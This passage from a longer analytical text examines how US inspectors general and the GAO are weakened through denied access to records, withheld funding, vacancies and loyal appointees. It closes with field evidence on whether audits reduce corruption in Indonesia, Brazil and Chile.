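Congress could discourage presidents from dismissing inspectors general without notice by using powers that the Court has not questioned. The Senate can still withhold its consent from nominees, as the Congressional Research Service noted. It could refuse to consider anyone for a post whose last holder was dismissed without notice to Congress. The president would then have no permanent replacement, and the 2022 limits would restrict the choice of acting head to people already working as inspectors general or in their offices. In June 2025, however, the Senate was advancing Trump's nominees for two of the plaintiffs' old jobs while their lawsuit was still before Judge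 Reyes.

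## Getting the information

An inspector general who keeps the job still needs evidence, and the department under inspection holds most of it. American law provides several ways to get it, but most work well only if the department cooperates.

### Five sources of evidence

Inspectors general rely mainly on their statutory right to the agency's records. If an official unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the agency. If the head does nothing, the inspector general can then complain to Congress.

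Direct access to a database is often better than asking for records. An inspector with a login can check that the data are complete and search for a suspect without alerting the suspect's colleagues, neither of which is possible with an extract prepared by the agency. But the agency can cancel the login, and the inspector general then has to complain to the same people as before.

An inspector general can subpoena outsiders such as contractors and banks, but not federal agencies. If the recipient refuses, the inspector general can ask a federal court to order compliance. It can therefore be easier to force a department's supplier to hand over documents than to force the department itself.

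Inspectors can also interview people under oath, and agencies normally require their staff to cooperate. But employees can refuse to incriminate themselves, and at most agencies an official who has resigned can refuse to talk at all. The GAO, Congress's auditor, also struggles to get witnesses to talk. When it studied a senator's long block on military promotions, none of twelve generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders would speak to it, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026).

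Whistleblowers can reveal things a watchdog would never have thought to ask about, and they don't need their department's approval. But the department can frighten them into silence, and their allegations usually need records to back them up. In April 2025, a computer specialist at the National Labor Relations Board told Congress that members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had unlawfully entered the board's case files and exposed the data to theft. The board's inspector general opened an investigation, and the GAO began its own review.

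The GAO concluded that DOGE had not accessed the board's systems, but the Daily Herald noted that the GAO's review covered only a limited period. A Wired article, reposted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), described a government report that also found no access to sensitive systems. The same report stated that the agency had deleted the records that would have shown any access, which makes the finding hard to rely on.

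### What "all records" meant

The 1978 Act gave inspectors general access to "all records" available to their agencies. The Justice Department's inspector general, Horowitz (2015), says in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* that the department did not question this until 2010. Before then, his office had seen some of the department's most sensitive files, including those on the September 11 attacks and on Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow.

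In 2010 and 2011, lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, decided that the office had no right to evidence from grand juries (the panels of citizens that decide in secret whether to bring charges), wiretap recordings, or credit information that the FBI had collected in security investigations. They also listed about ten other categories that might be off limits, such as medical records. This was a change in the FBI's legal position. "No law changed," Horowitz said in remarks quoted by Federal News Network.

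The new position delayed reviews of the Boston Marathon bombing and of Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let guns reach Mexican drug cartels. It also delayed two investigations into whether the FBI had retaliated against whistleblowers, so the FBI was withholding evidence about its own conduct. Horowitz eventually got the records, sometimes after months, and usually had to take the matter to senior officials himself. For the three disputed kinds of material, he needed permission from the attorney general or deputy attorney general, who could give it only if they decided his review would help them manage the department.

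In December 2014 Congress barred the department from spending money to deny Horowitz timely access. The FBI didn't change its position, and he reported four cases in which it had failed to provide records on time.

In July 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely backed the FBI. Its opinion, Department of Justice (2015), allowed disclosure to the inspector general in "most, but not all" circumstances. Each of the three secrecy laws has its own exceptions, and the opinion read them fairly broadly. For example, officials could share wiretap material if it would help the department's leaders supervise law enforcement, but not if its connection to law enforcement was "attenuated". Where no exception applied, the inspector general's right to "all records" did not override the secrecy law, because under a long-standing principle a general right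 of access does so only if Congress clearly says so.

This reading of the statutes was more defensible than its critics allowed. Officials who wrongly disclosed wiretap material could face penalties, including prosecution, so they had good reason to want clear instructions from Congress. Perkins and Uriarte (2015), testifying for the FBI and the Justice Department, stressed that Congress had written such detailed rules because the material was so sensitive.

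The opinion was less convincing on grand juries. In 1998 and 1999, the department had persuaded two federal judges that the inspector general's lawyers counted as government attorneys who could see grand jury evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel now disagreed. Yet lawyers in a less independent internal office, which investigates misconduct by the department's attorneys and answers to the attorney general, kept their access.

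Horowitz's main objection was that the department's employees would decide, case by case, what their own inspector could read. He also worried about other agencies, because more than a thousand laws restrict some kind of disclosure. The Commerce Department's inspector general had already been unable to finish an audit after the department's lawyers advised that sharing the records might break the law.

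Congress settled the legal question in December 2016 with the *Inspector General Empowerment Act*. Inspectors general now have timely access to all relevant records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access.

Requests for grand jury evidence follow a separate procedure. The attorney general has fifteen days to decide and may refuse only on listed grounds, such as a threat to an ongoing prosecution, a confidential source or national security. A refusal must be explained to Congress within thirty days. The Justice Department's own inspector general doesn't have to use this procedure, so Horowitz got everything he had argued for.

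The Act also requires inspectors general to describe in their regular reports any case where the agency restricted or significantly delayed access. But it created no penalty for an agency that refuses, and no way to take the dispute to court. Congress took six years to overturn a legal position that the FBI's lawyers had adopted without any change in the law.

### Stopping an inquiry for national security

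The secretaries of homeland security and the treasury are among the few department heads who can halt an inquiry. The 2016 Act let them withhold information without having to halt it, and let the energy secretary withhold nuclear secrets and intelligence.

At the Department of Homeland Security, the power comes from section 417, which covers inquiries involving matters such as intelligence, counterterrorism or other sensitive information. The secretary must give the inspector general written reasons for using it. The inspector general must then notify the president and Congress and say whether the reasons are sound.

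This compromise is sensible in principle. A secretary can use the power to protect an intelligence source, but has to give Congress the reason in writing, even if it is a bad one. However, a department can avoid explaining itself by failing to hand over the records without using the power.

### Homeland Security and its inspector general

On 2 March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the department's inspector general, wrote to congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Trump had appointed Cuffari in his first term and kept him when he dismissed other inspectors general in January 2025, so partisan hostility probably doesn't explain the complaint. The letter, which Peters (2026) attached to a letter of his own, lists eleven denials of access.

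Several of the denials concern databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement cut Cuffari's office off from a system it had used for about ten years. The Transportation Security Administration gave auditors extracts from its passenger-screening database but not direct access, so they could not check whether the extracts were accurate.

The most serious denial affected a criminal investigation with national security implications. In April 2025 Cuffari's office asked for access to a counterintelligence database. The department proposed conditions that would have revealed details of the investigation to people who might be connected to it. In July it promised access if the director of national intelligence approved. Cuffari obtained that approval in September, but his office still didn't get access.

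The department's intelligence office also refused to give Cuffari a routine security briefing, which he needed in order to see intelligence for a review of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump. The agency that owned the intelligence had already agreed to let him see it. In August 2026, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on another hampered inquiry, into disaster workers who avoided houses with Trump signs. Trump's supporters had good reason to want both inquiries finished, which suggests that the department's leaders were resisting inspection generally, not just protecting the president.

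Cuffari asked Kristi Noem, then the secretary, for help in December 2025. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied on 30 January. By Cuffari's account, Percival wanted him to justify his requests under "six distinct variables" that appear nowhere in the Inspector General Act. Percival accused him of seeking unlimited, continuous access to every system and warned of "fishing expeditions". Cuffari denied both charges. He pointed out that Percival had cited no statute limiting his access and that Noem had not invoked section 417, so the department had no legal ground for refusing.

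Cuffari seems to be right about most of the list. The department's argument is strongest on the databases, because the Act promises access to records and doesn't mention logins. An agency that promptly offers complete extracts might satisfy the Act's wording. That argument doesn't help the department with the criminal investigation or the security briefings, where it offered no workable alternative.

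Noem also asked Cuffari for a list of every open matter, including criminal investigations, so she could consider whether to stop any of them under section 417. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, objected to the general counsel's earlier "reminder" to Cuffari's staff that the provision existed. She said the provision gave the secretary many pretexts for halting an investigation. A department spokeswoman replied, in remarks carried by The Blaze, that section 417 was existing law and that Congress could change it.

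The spokeswoman was right about the law, but Congress gave secretaries that power to protect particular secrets. A secretary who read every open case looking for ones to stop would learn which of her officials were under criminal investigation.

Two days after Cuffari's letter, Noem denied blocking him and said he could see anything if he gave details. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, had already threatened to hold up Senate business until the department answered his questions, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026). Cuffari's legal rights stayed the same when Markwayne Mullin succeeded Noem, but The Daily Beast reported that Mullin encouraged staff to cooperate with the inspector general.

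Complaining to Congress can also be risky. Pasternak recounts in *Undoing Accountability* that René Rocque, the Education Department's acting inspector general, told House committees on 23 May 2025 that the department was unreasonably denying her access. Trump removed her on 4 June. In November he dismissed the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, who was reportedly about to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating. As with Paul Martin's dismissal from USAID, the timing doesn't prove Trump's motive.

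### Agencies that do not answer the GAO

Agencies can ignore the GAO's requests for information even though Trump can't dismiss its staff. NOTUS reported that GAO leaders told employees in May 2026 of "significant access issues" at five agencies, including the White House budget office and the departments of Commerce and Education. Some agencies had refused outright because the request came from a committee's senior minority member, in practice a Democrat. This is a weak reason, because the law lets the head of the GAO start an evaluation without a request from Congress.

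GAO analysts had to rely on court filings, official notices and press releases for a study of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. For *DOGE* (2026), an August report on DOGE staff, GAO asked 25 agencies for information, and ten had not provided it by late July. The White House answered some questions but supplied no documents or interviews. As a result, GAO could not determine how many DOGE staff had filed the financial disclosures that help reveal conflicts of interest.

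A second audit of DOGE, on data security, took eighteen months and covered six agencies. Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* that four gave incomplete information and that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with the audit. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two agencies disputed the GAO's authority to investigate. The GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether it followed the security rules.

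By contrast, the GAO had enough evidence to find that the Treasury had broken its own security rules when it gave a DOGE employee access to the government's payment systems. Agencies may therefore have a reason to withhold records, since supplying them risks a damaging finding and withholding them may lead only to a vague report.

Agencies also resisted before Trump's second term. Under President Joe Biden, the Education Department regularly delayed information about its troubled student aid form until members of Congress intervened. The GAO's general counsel told NOTUS that the office still gets what it needs for most of its work. The GAO doesn't count how many of its audits run into refusals, so it is hard to know how far cooperation has fallen.

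Unlike an inspector general, the GAO has a statutory right to sue for records, but suing is slow and has worked poorly in the past. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and the GAO did not appeal. Congress strengthened the right to sue in 2017. But in May 2026 the GAO's leaders advised staff to consider narrowing their requests, and to involve supervisors or members of Congress if an agency missed deadlines.

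National auditors elsewhere report similar trouble getting information. In the INTOSAI Development Initiative's surveys, the share reporting full access fell from 70 per cent in 2017 to less than half in 2023. Some auditors may have become more willing to complain, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### Who decides what stays secret

Some limits on access are reasonable. Grand jury secrecy protects witnesses from intimidation and spares people who are never charged. Wiretaps record private conversations, often with people nobody suspects. Anyone who handles evidence in a live prosecution may have to testify about it, which was one of Cuffari's own objections to the department's conditions. Databases of travellers or immigrants hold personal details that few officials should be able to browse.

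Most of these are stronger reasons for keeping information from the public than from an inspector. Inspectors general are still bound by the laws against public disclosure under the 2016 Act, and Horowitz testified that his office had handled sensitive material properly for 26 years. The Trump administration was also much less cautious about sharing information with its own team. The GAO recounts that a January 2025 executive order required agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems.

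A department usually knows best what harm a disclosure could do, but it also knows which records would embarrass it. When it decides for itself what to release, outsiders can't easily tell whether it withheld a record to prevent harm or to avoid embarrassment. Delay also helps the department, because inquiries become more expensive and officials leave their posts before anyone publishes a finding.

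Congress could build on the 2016 grand jury procedure, which sets a short deadline and lists the permitted reasons for refusal but leaves the decision to the attorney general. For other records, it could require departments to hand them over within fifteen days or give a listed reason in writing, and let a judge read the disputed records in private and rule within weeks. Judges already read documents privately in disputes over public requests for government records, though they might hesitate to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch. A few weeks would still be a long time in some criminal investigations, but it would be shorter than the eleven months Cuffari had been waiting for the counterintelligence database when he wrote to Congress.

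## Weakening a watchdog through budgets, vacancies and loyal appointees

An inspector general with a secure post and full access to records may still lack the money to hire auditors or the will to publish their findings. A government can therefore reduce scrutiny without abolishing the office or dismissing anyone.

| Method | Who controls it in the US | How visible it is to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
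| Cutting the budget | The president proposes, Congress decides | High, since the figures are public |
| Withholding approved money | The White House budget office | Low, unless a service stops |
| Losing staff | Mostly the administration, through hiring limits and offers to leave | Moderate, since personnel data appear months later |
| Leaving the post empty | The president and the Senate | High |
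| Choosing an acting head | The president, within limits set in 2022 | High |
| Appointing a loyal head | The president and the Senate | High for the appointment, low for its effects |
| Narrowing the work | The inspector general | Very low without leaks |
| Delaying or dropping reports | The inspector general, and the agency head for regular reports to Congress | Moderate for regular reports, very low for the rest |

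### Withholding money from the inspectors general's council

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains investigators, publishes reports from across the government and hosts many offices' websites and hotlines. Its Integrity Committee handles complaints against inspectors general themselves. The council has 34 permanent staff and is funded by contributions from its members and some direct funding from Congress, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*.

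The contributions go into an account that does not expire at the end of the year, so the council should be able to work through a government shutdown. But the OMB, the White House budget office, has to release ("apportion") money before an agency can spend it. In late September 2025 the OMB told the council that it would release nothing for the year beginning on 1 October. E&E News' *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog group* reported that the council had warned Congress it would have to send 25 employees home. Garcia and Raskin (2025), senior House Democrats, put the withheld money at $28 million or more.

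The websites of 28 inspectors general went offline. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* reports that an OMB spokesperson said inspectors general had become "corrupt" and "partisan" and, in some cases, "have lied to the public". As examples, the OMB cited a House investigation's allegation that the Pentagon's inspector general had misrepresented the timing of the National Guard's deployment on 6 January 2021, and a 2019 Justice Department report that found no evidence of political bias in the decision to open the Russia investigation.

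Even if both complaints were sound, they would be a poor reason to close the council. They concerned two of more than seventy offices, and the closure also shut down the committee that investigates dishonest inspectors general.

Two Republican committee chairs, Collins and Grassley (2025), told the OMB that Congress had already provided the money and that any review could happen while the council stayed open. The OMB soon released 5 million dollars for the council's pandemic oversight committee. The rest of the council got nothing until 17 November, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and two other groups filed in their lawsuit over the money. The OMB then released 4,287,000 dollars, about 15 per cent of the fund, to last until 30 January.

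Nextgov/FCW's *Inspector general group to be led by former Trump administration adviser* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the council had to ask the administration for money every quarter. The acting chair did not want to continue, and the inspectors general elected Cheryl Mason of the Department of Veterans Affairs, who ran unopposed.

House Republicans introduced a bill in July to abolish the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). The bill's supporters cited a GAO finding that the council often failed to meet requirements when it investigated inspectors general (Newhouse, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, 2026). That finding is a good reason to repair the council's Integrity Committee. But the bill, which a House committee approved in September, would give the White House authority to oversee inspectors general (American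 Oversight, *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability*, 2026). The administration could then decide which complaints against its own inspectors general to pursue.

People noticed the council's missing money because the websites disappeared. A smaller shortfall at one office could easily go unnoticed. In March 2025 the OMB took down the public database where it had to list its apportionments. After a court ordered it to restore the information, the OMB still kept some binding conditions in unpublished "spend plans", according to CREW's *Court once again shuts down OMB attempts to keep spending secret*. The judge ordered it to release those too.

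### Proposed cuts and lost staff

Trump's budget for 2027 would give inspectors general in cabinet departments 12 per cent less on average than they received in 2024. Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs* takes this figure from the agencies' budget documents. The proposed cuts are 28 per cent at Interior and Justice, 21 at Commerce, 13 at Transportation, 6 at Defense, 4 at State and 2 at Health and Human Services.

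Piper considers the pattern deliberate. The five offices facing the steepest combined losses of money and staff had all lost their inspectors general early in Trump's term, and none had a pending nominee. The State Department's office does not fit the pattern well, because it also had no confirmed head but faced one of the smallest cuts. An office without a permanent head may also be worse at arguing for money.

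Congress has so far refused to go along and has not let average funding fall since 2024. In January, Bogardus (2026) reported in *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver* that a spending bill kept funding roughly level for the inspector general offices at Energy, Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency.

Cabinet departments' inspectors general still lost 10 per cent of their staff on average in Trump's first year, and by 31 May 2026 their offices were 19 per cent smaller than in December 2024. An administration can leave vacancies unfilled or encourage people to resign without Congress's approval.

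These losses don't prove that anyone singled out the watchdogs. House Oversight Democrats linked some of them to the Deferred Resignation Program, which offered paid leave to civil servants across the government who agreed to resign. The Education Department announced in March 2025 that it was cutting its staff by nearly half, a larger share than its inspector general's office lost. But a department probably needs more inspection after losing nearly half its staff.

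### Fewer audits and investigations

The most widely quoted figures on output come from one analysis, the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), by Jaron León and Chris Piper, which counted the reports that inspectors general listed in their half-yearly reports to Congress. Between October 2025 and March 2026, inspector general offices in cabinet departments issued on average 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. Newhouse (2026) covered the analysis in July in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, and the Partnership revised parts of the analysis in August.

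The changes varied widely by department. Eleven departments issued fewer audit reports, including Education, whose office issued 66 per cent fewer, and two issued more. If the average weights every department equally, leaving out Education reduces the fall from 15 per cent to about 11. Three offices account for much of the decline in investigative reports, with falls of 59 per cent at Housing and Urban Development (HUD), 55 at the Treasury and 54 at Education. Without them, the average fall would be about 13 per cent.

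A shutdown closed much of the government for 43 of the 182 days in the period. León and Piper mention it as a cause of late publication, but it must also have interrupted audits and investigations wherever staff had to stay home. Trillions of dollars in pandemic relief had also given inspectors general an unusual amount to investigate in the comparison years, so some decline was likely under any president.

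Neither explanation accounts for the differences between departments. HUD, the Treasury and Education also lost the most staff, between 25 and 31 per cent each, and their investigative reports fell by about twice as much. León and Piper argue that a shrinking office gives up investigations first because most are optional. That is plausible, though frightened staff and uncooperative departments could produce the same result. The numbers are good evidence that inspectors general did less and that losing staff was one reason, but they don't distinguish between the other causes or measure the quality of the reports.

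Regular reports also came out later. Those covering April to September 2025 took 106 days to reach the public, twice the usual time, and Homeland Security's took nine months. The shutdowns explain part of the delay. Because the agency head has up to 90 days to release a report after the inspector general writes it, outsiders often can't tell which of them caused a delay. Most offices were back to their usual timing by the next round of reports.

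### Empty posts and acting heads

At the end of 2025, 55 per cent of the 38 inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* (2026). Piper puts the share at over 70 per cent in 2026, up from 32 per cent when Trump took office. Trump sent the Senate only nine nominees in 2025. But he didn't create every vacancy, since the Treasury's dates from 2019.

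An American inspector general's office, unlike Taiwan's Control Yuan, can keep working while its top post is empty, but it may not work as well. *Watching the Watchdogs*, by the campaign group POGO, argues that an acting head who wants the permanent job has a conflict of interest, because a tough report could offend the people who decide. The standard example is Charles Edwards, a former acting inspector general at Homeland Security. Senate investigators concluded in 2014 that he had delayed and changed reports to suit senior officials while hoping for the nomination.

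There is little research on the subject. The GAO surveyed inspectors general and their staff in 2018, and respondents mostly thought that vacancies made little difference to their offices' work. But people in an office are not the best judges of its independence, and the acting heads they had experience with were mostly career deputies who stepped up when the head left. Vacancies may have different effects when a president picks the acting head for other reasons.

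Brian Harrison, the career official whom Trump chose as HUD's acting inspector general in August 2025, told staff that Congress meant watchdogs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary", according to a recording NOTUS obtained for *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. Harrison also said that an inspector general's independence should reduce friction with the department. Less friction might help inspectors get documents sooner, but an office can also avoid friction by failing to find problems.

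### Appointees with ties to the administration

Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, before she became his department's inspector general. The Senate confirmed her on party lines in the summer of 2025. Her case is unusually well documented because several employees talked to reporters and she answered many of their accusations.

Mason's office used to publish early alerts about urgent problems. Employees told NOTUS that she ended them after Collins's staff complained that they were a distraction. Mason confirmed ending the alerts, which she said were burdensome and had little effect. She also confirmed that her office now briefs congressional committees only when it releases a report, and only if members ask. The committees previously received a week's notice.

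The best evidence against Mason is a set of drafts that NOTUS obtained. They included sections, missing from the published report, on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system. Mason told staff the subject was outside the report's scope. She also said her office was waiting for a clearer outline of the department's workforce goals before raising concerns about staffing cuts, and called medical staff's accounts of shortages "hearsay".

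Every inspector general has to decide what belongs in a report, and some interview evidence is weak. But an auditor can test claims about shortages against staffing records without waiting for the department to explain its goals. Each of Mason's explanations is reasonable, but together they mostly favour the department, and she acknowledged making changes in response to its leaders' concerns.

She says she has kept her independence and makes the final decisions alone. Her office has continued to criticise the department. FedScoop reported its finding that clinical staff were using AI chat tools without proper safeguards, which created "risks for patient safety". In October, employees made new complaints, accusing her of "watering down" oversight, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Trump’s IG pick at the VA is ‘watering down’ oversight*. Greenblatt (2026), whom Trump had dismissed as the Interior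 Department's inspector general, highlighted the employees' claim that colleagues no longer pursued some subjects because they expected her to block them. If that is true, even leaked drafts would not reveal most of the damage.

Critics of March Bell, Trump's choice for inspector general at Health and Human Services, object to his record before he took the job. They cited reports that he lost a state government post in 1997 after an audit found he had improperly approved a payment of nearly 8,000 dollars to a former colleague. They also accused him of being secretive about a 125,000-dollar advisory job under Virginia's governor, Government Executive (2025) reported. He had worked at the department in Trump's first term and led the Republican staff of a House inquiry into Planned Parenthood. The White House calls its nominees "highly-qualified and accomplished individuals". Bell's past gives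 some reason to doubt his judgement and impartiality, but it is much weaker evidence than Mason's conduct in office.

The clearest case of partisanship is Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman who became the Labor Department's inspector general. While in that post, he appeared with Trump at a campaign event in 2026 and urged people to "vote every Republican you can find". NOTUS reported that soon after taking office he had dismissed the career official in charge of investigations, who was leading an inquiry into the labor secretary. The secretary has since left office, and the findings had not been released by August. D'Esposito's office did not respond to NOTUS.

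A loyal inspector general can also turn the office against the president's opponents. One Trump appointee singled out Letitia James, New York's attorney general, while the administration was withholding funds from her state, according to *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*.

### Protecting the budget and the succession

Congress requires the president's budget to show how much each inspector general requested, and it lets inspectors general object if the president's figure is too low. The Transportation Department's office used this right to warn that a proposed cut to its budget would "substantially inhibit" its work. Listing the request separately makes a cut visible and gives Congress a reason to reject it. Some offices also have a minimum level of funding, and the GAO's own inspector general is seeking one, according to GAO OIG (2026).

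Multi-year funding would help offices work through shutdowns, but the OMB could still withhold the money. The council had to close even though its money never expired. Representative Rosa DeLauro's proposal to exempt inspectors general's funds from the OMB's control would address that problem. A simpler version would release the money automatically on the first day of the financial year.

Congress could take away the choice of acting head that the 2022 law left to the president, so that a career deputy always filled a vacancy. The deputy would know the office and would not owe the appointment to the president. But if the deputy was timid, the president would have little reason to nominate a permanent head, so the rule would need a deadline for nominations.

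Succession rules cannot keep out a loyalist whom the Senate confirms. Senator Tammy Duckworth's bill would bar presidents from nominating people who have served as political appointees in their own administrations. The bill would have excluded Mason, but probably not D'Esposito, who came from Congress.

Congress could also make it harder to drop a subject quietly by requiring each office to publish a list of the projects it starts, with a written reason whenever it cancels one or narrows its scope. Criminal investigations would need exceptions. Under such a rule, Mason could still have removed the sections on primary care doctors, but she would have had to explain the decision publicly.

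## What happens after a watchdog reports

A watchdog's reports can change nothing even when it has enough money, an honest leader and full access to records, because the people who have to act on its findings often work for the body it criticises.

### Six paths for a finding

Suppose an auditor finds that a ministry paid a contractor 120,000 dollars for work the contractor never did. The auditor can tell the ministry privately, which is quick and spares officials embarrassment. But only the ministry's managers can act on private advice, and if they ignore it, nobody outside the ministry will notice.

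A published recommendation lets outsiders see what the ministry should do. But the ministry still decides whether to act, and it may accept the recommendation and never carry it out. Someone has to check a year or two later whether it did, when the officials involved may have moved to other jobs and the auditor is busy with other work.

A parliamentary committee can question the ministry's officials in public. In Britain the government normally answers the Public Accounts Committee's reports in writing within two months. But committees have time for only some of an auditor's reports, and a majority loyal to the government may prefer to spend that time on something else.

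If a payment looks like fraud, the auditor can refer it to prosecutors. American inspectors general must report suspected federal crimes to the attorney general, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. They usually need proof that somebody meant to cheat, and an auditor who finds that a receipt is missing seldom has that proof.

Getting the money back takes several more steps. An American inspector general can label the 120,000 dollars a "questioned cost". It becomes a "disallowed cost" only if the agency's managers agree that the government shouldn't have paid. The agency then has to collect from a contractor who may dispute the debt or have gone bankrupt. The total of questioned costs therefore doesn't show how much money the government recovered.

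A few watchdogs can issue binding orders, as Ghana's auditor-general did over the payments to Kroll. The recipient must then obey or go to court, where the case can take years.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Some of the best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from Java. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a government grant of around 8,800 dollars. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a visit from the central government's audit agency. Before building began, Olken told villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that the auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

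To estimate how much money went missing, engineers dug holes in each finished road to measure the sand, rocks and gravel. They also surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken's team built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears without any theft. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

In villages with the usual small risk of an audit, 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages where an audit was certain. The size of this drop varies with the statistical method, but when Olken included culverts and retaining walls, it was about nine percentage points whichever method he used. The audits seem to have been worth the money, since they cost 335 dollars per village and reduced missing spending by about 468 dollars.

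Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of these villages, but mostly procedural faults such as incomplete receipts or unwritten bids. These may hide theft but don't prove it, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials probably had more to fear from their neighbours. Olken estimated that only about 6 per cent went missing in audited villages where the head faced an election within two years.

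Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road if the village faced an audit, and only about 30 per cent of all households had such work.

Olken also tried sending hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the total amount missing hardly changed, because villagers protected their own wages but not the project's gravel. Anonymous comment forms reduced the losses only when schools handed them out, since neighbourhood heads seem to have given them mostly to people who liked the project.

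Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reexamined this experiment. They found that villagers' participation did reduce the missing money, but only where no audit was due. People may leave the monitoring to auditors when they know an audit is coming.

### Brazilian mayors, voters and courts

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of ten to fifteen auditors spends a week or two in each town. The comptroller publishes the results and sends them to the federal audit court, prosecutors, the police, local judges and the town council, so several bodies can act on a finding at the same time.

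In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) examined whether voters used the reports. They studied 373 mayors eligible for re-election in October 2004. The lottery had sent auditors to some towns before the election and to others afterwards, so Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors whose voters knew about a bad audit with mayors whose equally bad audit came after the vote.

On average, publishing an audit made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. But it reduced that chance by 7 percentage points where auditors had found two corrupt violations, and by almost 14 where they had found three. Local radio made voters' reactions stronger. Publishing an audit that found two violations lowered the chance of re-election by 11 points in towns with one station, and publishing a clean audit raised it by 17 points in towns with local radio.

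The main estimates leave out the 11 mayors with more than five violations. When they are included, a straight-line estimate is no longer statistically significant, though a curved one still shows voters punishing mayors with three violations. The study is therefore good evidence that voters react to bad audits, but weaker evidence of how much they react.

By February 2015 the audit lottery had reached 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the repeat visits to test whether an audit changes later behaviour. In each round they compared previously audited towns with towns being audited for the first time, and found 8 per cent less corruption in the previously audited group. An audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor, by 20 per cent.

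Mayors seem to have feared the courts more than the voters. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, but Avis and colleagues found no significant difference between how second-term mayors and those who could stand again responded. In a 2017 version of the paper, they used a mathematical model of mayors and voters to attribute 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to fear of legal costs, 28 per cent to fear of losing votes, and less than 1 per cent to voters choosing more honest mayors.

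The 72 per cent estimate is uncertain because it depends on the model's assumptions, and the direct comparisons between groups of mayors are imprecise. But legal action rose mostly in municipalities with a local judicial district, which supports the legal explanation. That explanation also fits the election results. Voters did punish exposed mayors, but they can do so only every four years and only if the mayor stands again, whereas prosecutors can act at any time.

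Appointed officials may have less to fear from audits. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* found that senior Brazilian bureaucrats stayed in office after an audit even when the auditors had strong evidence of corruption.

Avis and colleagues measured corruption by what the auditors found, so some mayors may have learned to hide it rather than reduce it. The researchers looked for signs of this, such as a move into other kinds of fraud, and found none. Misconduct is harder to hide from physical measurements, such as the test holes Olken had dug in roads and the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

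### Chilean officials avoid the checklist

Chile's government wanted its agencies to buy more through public auctions open to any qualified firm, and less through direct contracts with suppliers they pick themselves. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) found that audits led agencies to use fewer auctions and more direct contracts. Fewer suppliers competed, and more contracts went to small firms, local firms and firms that had sold to the agency before.

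The national comptroller used a secret score to help decide which agencies to audit in 2011 and 2012. Agencies just above a cut-off were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than otherwise similar agencies just below it. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Gerardino and colleagues found that the share of spending through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower just above the cut-off, and the share through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. Agencies justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies, a claim auditors find hard to disprove later.

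The likely cause was the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks for auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. In a sample of 105 contracts for which the comptroller recorded every check, auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many faults. An official who ran an honest auction therefore had many more chances to make a mistake than one who bought directly from a familiar supplier.

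Formal penalties for such mistakes were fairly rare, but officials had to explain themselves to their superiors. In a survey, 73 per cent of the purchasing officers thought the overall consequences were at least as bad as losing 5 per cent of the next year's income.

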